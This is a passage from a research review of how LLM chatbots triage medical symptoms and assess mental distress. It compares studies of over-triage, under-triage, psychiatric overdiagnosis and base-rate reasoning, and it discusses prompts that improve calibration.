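The 35% and 48% in the paper's abstract are the shares of cases that ChatGPT Health judged correctly, although the abstract puts them next to the word "failures". At the ends of the triage scale, errors can go in only one direction, so any model that favours the middle levels will over-triage harmless cases and under-triage emergencies. ChatGPT Health did not send any of the harmless cases to an emergency department, and most of its errors on them were advice to arrange a routine appointment.

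People at home rarely have blood results, so the versions with symptoms alone are closer to what users usually tell a chatbot. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the harmless cases in those versions, compared with 34% when the vignette included test results or other findings. In one case, a 24-year-old man had a slight temperature and had had a sore throat for three days, but could eat and drink. When he also reported a negative test for strep (a bacterial throat infection) and a normal white blood cell count, ChatGPT Health always told him to stay at home. Without those results, it told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses.

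The physicians thought he should stay at home either way. ChatGPT Health responded sensibly to the normal results, which make strep less likely, but it apparently started from too high a probability of strep. It may instead have estimated the risk correctly and still favored a test, since its answers mentioned the complications that treatment can prevent. The 95% comes from only four harmless vignettes, each with 16 variations, so it could easily differ for other complaints.

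The figure for emergencies covers only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health detected a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, it identified the emergency in all 128 responses.

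The chatbot sent the man with the sore throat to a doctor but didn't send the asthma patient to hospital, so general overcaution doesn't explain both results.

### Forced letters and free text

Ramaswamy's team made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro and others replied that this format, rather than the models' ability, had caused the failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their reply, added a much larger experiment and softened the claim.

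The clearest evidence for the original claim is an asthma case that five models answered 25 times in each of two formats. When they had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro not at all. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

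Fraile Navarro and colleagues got different results when they gave six models the 60 vignettes from the original study. The models were right 81.8% of the time with the original prompt and 78.7% when the same facts appeared in a patient's words and the models answered in free text. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt and 50% with free text. Requiring the models to answer the patient's message with a letter lowered it to 21%.

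The 50% miss rate is less alarming than it sounds because every miss was advice to see someone the same day. The scoring had no same-day level, so it counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to go sooner if another sign appeared. The researchers no longer argue that natural conversation corrects the models' failures. They did not test ChatGPT Health, but its released answers to the same four vignettes, without the variations, contain one miss.

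The reply provides much less evidence about people who are well, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't report separate results for the harmless cases. The overall accuracy of 81.8% means that the models got the equivalent of about 11 of the 60 vignettes wrong. Only eight vignettes had staying at home as the single correct answer, so the models could have got all eight wrong, or all eight right, and still had the same score. The researchers have published the models' raw answers, so someone could calculate the accuracy on those eight.

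We also can't assume that requiring models to answer with a letter pushes their answers on harmless cases in one direction. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a related study of small open models, reports that multiple choice helped some of them and hurt others. Instructions had similarly mixed effects in the larger experiment. One prompt told models to act as an experienced clinician and to distinguish a condition's seriousness from its urgency. It raised GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy from 74% to 90% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 81% to 67%.

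### A low threshold or a wrong estimate

Better evidence about format and over-triage comes from psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 written cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. For each case, the chatbot received one long message with all the relevant facts and then chose a level.

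In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the case needed. They under-triaged 5.5% of the emergencies, always by one level. They were right about 94% of emergencies and 46% of routine cases, but only 20% of the cases that needed assessment within a week. When the researchers removed the definitions of the four levels and asked for one sentence of advice, over-triage fell from about 46% of all answers to 40%, so making the chatbots answer with a letter explains little of the over-triage here.

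Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked whether the chatbots couldn't tell urgent cases from less urgent ones, or could tell them apart but set their thresholds too low. One common way to describe the difference is

log odds of choosing level k or higher = b × (true urgency) − cₖ

A larger b means the chatbot distinguishes better between cases. The cₖ values are its thresholds, and lowering them makes every answer more urgent without affecting how well it tells cases apart.

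Suppose four people each need a different level of care: routine, within a week, within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate. A chatbot advises each of the first three to seek care one level too urgently and gets the emergency right. Only one of its four answers is correct, but it never rates a less urgent case above a more urgent one. We could correct two of the three errors, without changing the answer for the emergency, by reading its "within a week" as "routine" and its "24 to 48 hours" as "within a week". The person who needed care within 24 to 48 hours would still be told to go immediately, because the chatbot gave that person the same answer as the emergency.

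The real chatbots resembled this one. They ranked the cases similarly and differed mainly in their thresholds. The researchers derived a relabelling rule for each chatbot from messages written by Claude Opus 4.6, then applied it to GPT-5.4's messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots recognised as many emergencies as before. Because both sets of messages describe the same cases, this doesn't show that the rules would work for new patients.

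A chatbot that sends people with harmless symptoms to a doctor may be estimating the risk correctly and applying a low threshold out of caution, or it may be overestimating the risk. Both can produce exactly the same advice. Suppose one chatbot estimates risks correctly and sends people to a doctor when the risk is above 0.05%. Another overstates every risk twentyfold and sends people when its estimate is above 1%. Both send everyone whose true risk is above 0.05% and nobody else, so someone who saw only the advice would conclude that both had a threshold of 0.05%.

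In the previous section's formula for stated odds, the second chatbot has a k of about 20, which could come from leaving out the people who aren't ill. The threshold analysis therefore makes it unlikely that over-triage comes mainly from confusing mild cases with severe ones, but it can't distinguish caution from this form of base-rate neglect. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest two possible causes of over-triage. Training text full of stories about people getting worse could inflate the estimates, which would be base-rate neglect, and safety training could lower the threshold, which would be caution.

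In a different kind of neglect, a model gives prevalence too little weight and so overstates rare conditions more than common ones. It would then rank some rare, unlikely conditions above common ones that need more attention. The chatbots' fairly good ordering is only weak evidence against this, because the cases at different levels were written to differ in severity and nothing in the test depended on how common each condition is.

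Asking chatbots for a probability as well as advice would distinguish between the two explanations, but none of the main triage studies compared chatbots' risk estimates with their advice.

Some over-triage may also reflect disagreement among clinicians about what care a patient needs. Pairs of clinicians who rated the psychiatric cases agreed only 63% of the time, and less often on the intermediate levels than on routine cases and emergencies. But the chatbots still tended to rate cases as more urgent than the clinicians had agreed they were.

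A company's test of its own telephone triage system fits the idea that models lack suitable thresholds. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) report in *ALLMTS* that models working from a nurse's intake notes over-triaged up to half of the cases in one subset. When the system made a model choose a nursing guideline and answer its questions one by one, over-triage fell to at most 2%, and under-triage stayed low. The guideline sets the urgency for each combination of answers, so the model doesn't have to judge it. But the guidelines also incorporate knowledge about common and rare causes, so this result doesn't show whether the over-triage came from caution or bad estimates either.

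### How the choice of cases affects the errors

The same model can give overly cautious advice in one study and unsafe advice in another. In the 45 cases of Kopka and colleagues, whenever GPT-3.5 made an error, it recommended care that was too urgent. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 on 37 patients from an emergency department. Its advice was unsafe for 41% of them and too cautious for none. GPT-4's advice was unsafe for 22% and too cautious for 3%.

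Differences in prompts and in the information available may explain some of this, but the choice of cases also affects which errors are possible. People who go to an emergency department often need urgent care, so a model has few chances to over-triage them. In a collection of minor complaints, almost any error will be over-triage. Studies should report errors separately for people who need care and people who don't, because a combined figure depends on the researchers' choice of cases as well as the model's behaviour.

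*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports the most favourable recent result. It tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. The models over-triaged 5% to 7% of the time and under-triaged 5% to 13%. A third of the responses concerned high-risk cases, where over-triage is hardly possible, but even if every over-triaged answer came from the other two thirds, the rate among those would be only 8% to 11%.

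That is far below the rates in the other studies. The scoring was more lenient, since it also accepted answers that the researchers had listed in advance as reasonable alternatives, and the topic was narrower. Still, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are newer than any model in the studies by Kopka's and Ramaswamy's teams, so the best chatbots of late 2026 may not send nearly everyone to a doctor. However, *Sense and Sensitivity*, a September 2026 benchmark that compares models with physicians, reports that even strong models sometimes recommend unnecessary care, miss needed care, and change their advice when the patient's wording changes in ways that don't matter medically.

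### When people describe the symptoms themselves

In all of these tests, someone other than the person asking chose the facts the model saw, or at least selected a clear description. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the symptoms. They gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

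When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right level of care about 44% of the time. They were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

Part of the problem was that people gave only some of the necessary information in their opening message, as happened in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants also left relevant conditions out of their answers after the models had mentioned them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct, so people had to pick out the right one without knowing how likely each was.

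In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but they also note that only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly. A sudden onset is strong evidence of such bleeding, so it should change the answer. GPT-4o's mistake was to reassure the first person without asking how the headache began, especially as the other symptoms were already worrying.

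The chatbots did not clearly make people more cautious. Participants in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. A random GPT-4o user had a 53.6% chance of choosing more urgent care than a random member of the control group, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. This difference was not significant after allowing for the number of comparisons.

This makes it risky to estimate unnecessary visits from a model's over-triage rate. People may ignore the advice, leave out the symptom that would have triggered it, or have planned to see a doctor anyway. However, most of the study's ten scenarios described conditions that needed medical care, and only a few were minor, such as a cold or hay fever. The participants weren't ill or frightened. The study was done in 2024, and newer chatbots may ask better questions.

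### Following real users

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that researchers have tested these systems on selected patients rather than on the mix of people who turn up with an unexplained complaint. To find out whether chatbots send too many healthy people to a doctor, researchers would have to follow the people who ask them about symptoms, most of whom are not seriously ill.

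A study could recruit users when they ask about a new symptom and record what they plan to do before they see the answer. If 60% of those with minor complaints already plan to see a doctor, and 65% do so after reading the answer, the chatbot may have changed only a few decisions even if it recommended a visit to nearly everyone. The study would need a comparison group to attribute even that difference to the chatbot, because some people change their minds as their symptoms change. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the advice would provide one.

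The researchers would then need to decide which visits were unnecessary. Doctors could judge each case from what the person knew when they asked the chatbot, without seeing its advice or the outcome. The final diagnosis is not enough to judge by, since a visit can be sensible even if the doctor finds nothing wrong. Medical records over the following months would show whether anyone who stayed at home had a serious illness.

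Judging a system by patient outcomes can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by its advice alone. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes a study at 16 Kenyan clinics in which a model advised the clinicians. The researchers found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases, but a later review found that no patient had come to harm. Such a review can still miss harm that is rare or slow to appear.

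False alarms are common enough to measure with a few hundred people, but measuring missed illness takes far more. If the true rate of serious illness among people told to stay at home is p, the chance of finding none in n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% at about n = 3,000. So we would need to find no serious illness among about 3,000 people a chatbot told to stay at home to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a model that recommends self-care as rarely as GPT-5.2 did, finding those 3,000 people would take hundreds of thousands of users.

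## Whether models label ordinary distress as mental disorder

A doctor can check a chatbot's warning about a brain tumour with a scan, but no scan or blood test can show whether someone who has slept badly and cried a lot since a divorce has depression. Clinicians decide by comparing what the person tells them with written criteria, so any study of whether chatbots overpathologize distress depends on those criteria and on who applies them.

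### Where the manuals draw the line

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) separates disorder from ordinary distress mainly by duration, impairment and context. A major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, relationships or daily life. Generalised anxiety disorder requires six months of excessive worry. The DSM's general definition of mental disorder excludes expected reactions to a common stress or loss, such as a death in the family.

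Experts dispute these rules. Until 2013, the DSM generally ruled out a diagnosis of depression in the first two months after a bereavement. The fifth edition dropped that exception, so a clinician can now diagnose depression two weeks after a death. Critics objected that this would turn grief into an illness, and supporters replied that bereaved people can have depression that needs treatment. Some clinicians think the criteria leave out too many people whom treatment could help.

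Clinicians also disagree about individual patients. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and reached different conclusions. Psychiatrists responded with explicit criteria and structured interviews, but they still disagree.

Near the boundary between ordinary distress and mental disorder, then, experts can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is wrong. Errors are easier to establish in cases further from that boundary. For example, someone who has been sad for three days but still goes to work and sees friends does not meet the criteria for major depression.

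### Extra diagnoses for textbook patients

*Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on cases from a teaching book that accompanies the DSM. Asked for diagnoses directly, the best model, GPT-4o, found 76.7% of the book's diagnoses, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct.

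The researchers then adapted decision trees from a professional handbook on telling disorders apart. The model answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time, and the answers led to a diagnosis, so the model no longer had to name a disorder itself (Dolan, 2026, *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*). This raised GPT-4o's positive predictive value to 65.3%, but its sensitivity fell to 70.9%.

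These percentages imply that, for every 100 intended diagnoses, GPT-4o made roughly 77 correct diagnoses and 113 wrong ones when it answered directly, and about 71 correct and 38 wrong with the trees. The trees therefore removed about 75 wrong diagnoses but also about 6 correct ones. The models misread clinical terms in the trees, such as "ego-dystonic" (used of thoughts that feel foreign to the person having them), until the researchers reworded the questions.

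*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) used 106 cases with 163 intended diagnoses to compare two ordinary models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two that reason before answering, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tested a check called self-verification. They showed a model two of its own diagnoses at a time, asked whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other better, and dropped any diagnosis the model didn't keep.

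| Model (Sarma and colleagues) | Diagnoses given | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257 | 124 | 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the check | 200 | 121 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 125 | 108 |
| GPT-4.1, with the check | 192 | 120 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 213 | 127 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the check | 188 | 121 | 67 |
| o3-pro | 183 | 135 | 48 |
| o3-pro, with the check | 166 | 126 | 40 |

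Reasoning and the check each raised the positive predictive value significantly, and neither changed sensitivity significantly. The best result was 78%, for o3-pro with the check. (That is the average over patients. Pooling all the diagnoses in the table gives 76%.)

The check was much more useful for the weaker models. It removed 57 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's diagnoses, 54 of them wrong, and 17 of o3-pro's, of which 8 were wrong and 9 were correct. The share of correct diagnoses still rose slightly for o3-pro, because the removed diagnoses were correct less often than the rest, but a patient might reasonably prefer the unchecked list.

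Both studies show that models give too many diagnoses. They are weaker evidence that models diagnose disorders in healthy people, because nearly everyone in the second set of cases had a disorder, and the first set came from the same book. The wrong diagnoses were usually extra or incorrect labels for people who were ill. Such errors can still do harm, but they differ from telling a tired parent that they have depression. Sarma and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to people who diagnose themselves online. The 78% figure would also be lower in any group where few people have a disorder.

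### One patient without a diagnosis

One of the 106 patients had no disorder, according to the book's authors. All four models diagnosed at least one anyway.

A single case is weak evidence of how often models mislabel healthy people. When a model fails its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Testing four models on the same patient doesn't solve this, because that patient may have been unusually hard to judge. A teaching case that ends with no diagnosis is likely to be hard, since its lesson depends on the patient seeming at first to have a disorder.

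The prompt also made the right answer, no diagnosis, hard to give, because it included the statement that the text "describes a patient with one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses". The check couldn't correct the mistake, since it stopped when one diagnosis was left.

A study that asked a more open question got the opposite result, also from a single healthy person. Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns vs. Patients*, used Polish interviews in which six patients with personality disorders and one healthy volunteer told their life stories. They gave each transcript to each of 16 models and variants three times, without a list of diagnoses to choose from. The models called the volunteer healthy in 42 of 48 attempts (87.5%).

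In the same study, the models overdiagnosed one personality disorder and usually missed another. Three of the patients had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods, relationships and self-image. The models identified it 97.9% of the time, but they also gave the diagnosis to people who didn't have it, so only 72.7% of their borderline diagnoses were correct. The other three patients had narcissistic personality disorder, which the models identified just 3.5% of the time. Drożdż and colleagues suggest that models may avoid the word "narcissism" because it sounds like a moral judgment.

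Some models also called patients healthy. GPT-4o did so in 10 of its 18 attempts with the six patients, GPT-4.1 in 5, and each version of GPT-5 in 2 or 3. The models seem to have been biased towards a particular diagnosis, and some also seem to have had a fairly high threshold for making any diagnosis. A general tendency to overdiagnose can't explain these results.

Six experienced clinicians read the same transcripts and agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. On average they gave the correct diagnosis for 51% of the seven people, while most of the models scored 57%. The study included too few people, and the clinicians agreed too little, to rank models against clinicians, but the results show how hard the task is.

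### When models hold back

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about people without a disorder. The study used interviews in which 555 adults described stressful experiences, how they felt and how they coped. The interviewers did not ask directly about psychiatric symptoms. In separate structured interviews, clinicians found a current mental disorder in 51.7% of the participants, so almost half had none.

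Five models read each transcript and answered yes or no for depression, anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and any disorder. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy, 86% on depression. But only 14.6% of participants had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 85% of the time. For anxiety disorder, the same program would have been right 73% of the time, compared with 72% for the best model.

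GPT-4o Mini was right about anxiety disorder for only 49% of the 555 participants, which is low enough to show that it overdiagnosed. It was wrong about roughly 283 people. Only 150 participants had an anxiety disorder, so at most 150 of these errors were missed cases. The model must therefore have diagnosed the disorder in at least 133 of the 405 people who didn't have it, or about a third.

Zhu and colleagues focused more on the cases that models missed. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote a short explanation before each answer. When it missed an anxiety disorder or PTSD, the explanation tended to include more symptoms than when it got the diagnosis right. Explanations for missed anxiety disorders also included more signs that the person was functioning, was coping or had support. Such signs made a "yes" less likely on all four questions, while signs of impairment made a "yes" more likely on the questions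 about the three specific disorders.

The researchers see a risk that models discount real symptoms when a person is still functioning. But the DSM includes impairment in what makes distress a disorder, so a model that gives weight to preserved functioning is partly following the manual. A model would be wrong to treat coping as proof that someone is well, since people can cope while suffering greatly. These results also come from counting keywords in the models' explanations, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

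*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians can be more inclined than a model to see symptoms. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia. The 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, watched the interviews on video, and the ten models read transcripts. Both clinicians and models rated 100 possible symptoms in each interview as present, absent or impossible to assess, and an expert panel set the correct ratings.

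GPT-5.1 was right 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the average clinician. It wrongly rated a symptom as present in 19 of 300 ratings, compared with 30 for the clinicians' most common answer. GPT-5.1's typical mistake, made 28 times, was to call a symptom impossible to assess when the experts thought it was absent.

Part of this restraint came from the format, since a transcript doesn't show a patient's face or movements. But GPT-5.1 still used "not assessable" more often than the clinicians for symptoms that don't depend on sight (19.4% of ratings versus 11.4%). When the clinicians rated a symptom that the experts considered impossible to assess, they called it absent more often (28 times) than present (16 times). All three simulated patients were severely ill, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.1 would be equally restrained with someone in ordinary distress.

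### Invented patients and provoked diagnoses

When models invent patients, they exaggerate how common depressive symptoms are. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about how often a person has had eight symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual threshold for a possible depressive disorder. Keough described people only by race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and told the models to answer according to how likely symptoms were in that group.

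Of the simulated patients whom Keough could compare with national survey data, 18.2% scored 10 or more, versus 7.5% of American adults. Average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, depending on the group. Reading the cases individually would not have revealed the excess, because 97.3% of the simulated patients with raised scores had at least one of the two core symptoms that a diagnosis of depression requires.

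The models also got the spread of scores wrong, simulating too many people who were mildly unhappy and too few who were well or very ill. In the survey, 77.1% of adults scored between 0 and 4, and 15.4% scored between 5 and 9. The models put 55.3% of their patients between 5 and 9. None of these 14,400 simulated patients scored 20 or more, although about 1 adult in 170 does.

The survey data cover 2005 to 2018, and scores have risen since. Using data from 2021 to 2023 lowers the excess by about a point but doesn't remove it. The prompts also described a screening, and people screened in clinics have more symptoms than the general public. When Keough compared the simulated patients with real primary care patients, about half the excess remained.

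A model that invents gloomy patients might still correctly identify a real user as healthy, because the user supplies the symptoms. The result is more relevant to the base rates that models assume. If a model assumed that 18.2% of people have depression when the true share is 7.5%, its odds of depression would be 2.7 times too high before accounting for the person's mood. Keough didn't test whether models make this assumption when they assess a real user.

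Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, studied overpathologizing and six other kinds of harm in simulated counselling sessions. They rated each session from 1 to 5 for severity and counted a rating of 2 or more as a failure. For overpathologizing, a 2 means the chatbot offers a speculative diagnosis, a 3 means it uses one disorder to explain everything, and a 4 means it recommends a full psychiatric evaluation on thin evidence.

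Suppose someone writes that they have avoided their friends since losing their job. A chatbot would be at level 2 if it suggested they may have social anxiety disorder, level 3 if it also blamed the disorder for the lost job and an old quarrel with a brother, and level 4 if it told them to get a full psychiatric evaluation. The scale mixes labels with advice, and a clinician might well consider a confident false diagnosis more harmful than an unnecessary evaluation, which could at least find that nothing is wrong.

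Eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, overpathologized in 90% to 100% of tests designed to provoke harmful answers. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the client and judged the answers. It could revise its approach up to five times if it didn't get a harmful answer. The rate of overpathologizing was already 71% to 100% before any revision. These figures don't estimate how often it happens to real users, because even the opening prompts were aimed at a particular kind of harm. The study shows that overpathologizing is easy to provoke, which matters for people who push a chatbot to confirm a diagnosis they already suspect.

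### One interview, 880 ratings

Lin's study helps explain why results differ so much between models. It applied 880 automatic raters to interviews with 189 people who had filled in the PHQ-8 themselves. Each rater combined one of 11 open models with an instruction, an answer format and a scoring method.

The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people explained 10.5%. Even among the raters that ranked people reasonably well, 35% on average flagged someone who had reported few or no symptoms.

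In typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking people with a positive PHQ-8 result above those without one. In the study, 30% of people had a positive result.

| Per 100 people (Lin) | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as depressed | 24 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged, out of 30 | 16 | 29 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of 70 | 8 | 51 |

Mistral overdiagnoses depression and Qwen misses half the cases, so testing only one of them would give a misleading picture of language models in general. The main difference is that Mistral gives everyone higher scores. Chatbots in psychiatric triage likewise ranked cases similarly but applied different thresholds.

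Small changes to the answer format and instructions also affected the results. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points. An instruction to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the share by 27 points. Whether to include that instruction is a matter of judgment, because someone who doesn't mention their appetite probably hasn't lost it, but may not have been asked.

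Adjusting each rater's threshold to flag the right share of people, based on 40 people with known scores, raised average accuracy from 61% to 75%. A program that never flagged anyone would have scored about 70%. Knowing the base rate can correct how many people a model flags, but not which people it flags. The adjustment also halved the disagreement between raters, but two of them still disagreed about one person in five.

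All of Lin's models were small, and none reasoned before answering. The PHQ-8 is also a questionnaire rather than a diagnosis, so some people counted as wrongly flagged by the raters may have had a disorder, and some counted as correctly flagged may not have.

### Distress in everyday posts

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) comes closest to a test on ordinary troubles. It uses 1,198 posts from Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. None of the forums is mainly about mental health. People from each community rated the distress in its posts as none, mild, or moderate or worse, and outsiders rated the same posts without knowing where they came from.

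For posts in which the community saw little or no distress, the ratings from the open models in the study matched the community's only 31% to 44% of the time, mostly because the models rated the distress too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to overrate distress in these posts, but Claude Opus 4 did not.

| Compared with the community's rating (Aquilina and colleagues) | Too high | Too low |
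|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 19% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10% | 34% |

Across all the posts, GPT-5's errors were split between overrating and underrating distress as evenly as those of the human outsiders. It overrated posts with little distress and underrated 39% of those with moderate or severe distress, so its ratings were too close to the middle of the scale, much as those of Keough's models were for invented patients. Some of this is unavoidable, as it was at the two ends of the triage scale. Gemini's errors, however, suggest a general tendency to overrate distress, and Claude's suggest a tendency to underrate it.

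Telling the open models which community a post came from, and asking them to take that community's perspective, made them overrate distress less often but underrate it more often. The total error rose for the men's forum.

However, a person with no mental disorder can be severely distressed when posting about a miserable week, and a model that rates the distress correctly may still mislabel it as a disorder. The researchers also selected most of the posts for emotional language, so the posts aren't typical of the forums as a whole.

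### The missing test

None of these studies gave models many messages from ordinary people with ordinary troubles and counted how many the models answered with a diagnosis. A study that did this could recruit new parents, students before exams, and people who have recently lost a job, a partner or a relative. They would write to a chatbot in their own words, with no prompt implying that they have a disorder. Two clinicians who hadn't seen the chatbot's answers would then interview each person, so that the study could also measure how often clinicians disagree. A second interview a few months later would show whose distress had passed.

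A study could measure a mislabelling rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points with about 1,000 people who don't have a disorder. It would also need people who do, since otherwise a chatbot that never mentions a disorder would get a perfect score. The researchers should separately count "you have depression", "this could be depression" and advice to see a professional, because a person can need help without having a disorder.

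Pairs of messages could show whether a model applies the manual's criteria or just responds to a message's resemblance to depression. In one message, the writer might have felt hopeless and slept badly for three days since a breakup but still be going to work. In the other, the writer would have felt the same way for two months and stopped going to work. A model that applies the criteria should be much more likely to mention depression in the second case, while one that responds to resemblance would give both people much the same answer.

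## How to make models state base rates and normal variation

Suppose a 35-year-old writes that they have had a headache for four days and asks whether it could be a brain tumour. With the figures from earlier sections, a good reply might be:

> That's very unlikely. The most likely cause is a tension headache or a migraine. Headaches are common even in healthy people, and four to five in ten adults have one in any two-week period. Among British patients who saw their family doctor about a headache and had no other neurological symptoms, about 1 in 1,000 had a brain tumour. Your chance is probably no higher. You need to be seen in an emergency department now if the headache came on suddenly and severely, or if you also have a seizure, confusion, weakness on one side, or a fever with a stiff neck. Otherwise, you should see your doctor if it keeps getting worse or hasn't gone in two weeks. Do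 you have any of these signs?

The reply gives a count because readers take "rare" to mean about 10%, and many people reason better with counts than with percentages. It also names the group the count comes from, so that readers can tell when the number doesn't fit them. Someone who has had lung cancer, which can spread to the brain, shouldn't rely on a figure for ordinary headache patients. The two-week limit is an example, and doctors would have to choose the real one.

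The question at the end matters as much as the number. If the person says they have also been confused, the risk based on the British records is about 72 in 1,000 instead of 1. The chatbot should then withdraw its reassurance, not just add a warning to it.

Other complaints need a different description of what is normal. If a blood result is just outside the normal range, the chatbot should explain that healthy people often get such results, especially when they have many tests. If someone has felt hopeless for three days since a breakup, it should say that this is a common reaction and that three days is too short for a diagnosis of depression. It should still ask whether they feel safe, because people can need help without having a disorder.

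### Looking up the base rate

A chatbot with web access could look up the risk instead of relying on memory, but an ordinary search for the symptom is a poor way to find it. White and Horvitz found that search results exaggerate the link between headaches and brain tumours. The chatbot should look for studies that followed people with the symptom and check who those people were.

The model also has to check what the number already includes. The British figure of 1 in 1,000 accounts for headache, so multiplying it by headache's likelihood ratio would count the headache twice.

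A model given the right base rate may not use it. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told small open models how often a coin landed heads, then measured the probability the models gave to heads on the next flip. Models not trained to follow instructions mostly gave heads a probability between 60% and 80%, whatever rate the prompt stated. Models with that training did better but still favoured heads.

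Showing the models actual coin flips worked better than stating the percentage. Three flips helped noticeably, but even 100 did not remove the error completely. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the error came from the models' starting estimates and that the updating was roughly correct. Morgan's team found the same for doctors and mammograms. But examples are impractical for conveying a risk of 1 in 1,000, because the prompt would need thousands of patients. Larger models may not need them, since Li and Rui got GPT-4o to use a stated base rate just by asking it to "compute" the answer.

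### Prompts that ask for a typical case

Prompts can also make models less likely to send people with minor complaints to a doctor. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested two new prompts on ten OpenAI models, using the 45 real cases from Kopka's earlier work, and collected 13,500 answers.

Both prompts are based on research into how experienced people decide under uncertainty. The "recognition-primed" prompt tells the model to check whether the situation matches a typical case, recall the usual decision for it, and imagine carrying that decision out to see whether it would work. The "data-frame" prompt tells the model to form an interpretation, look for facts that don't fit, and compare alternatives.

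| Correct advice, all ten models (Kopka and Feufel) | Ordinary prompt | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care cases | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| Cases that needed a doctor, but not urgently | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Emergencies (two cases) | 100% | 98% | 99% |

GPT-4.1 never recommended self-care with the ordinary prompt, but with the recognition-primed prompt it recommended self-care in 43.8% of its answers to the self-care cases. However, its accuracy on the cases that needed an ordinary appointment fell from 90% to 83.3%. Writing out an analysis can't fully explain the improvement, since o4-mini, which already reasons before it answers, also improved from 46.9% to 63.8%.

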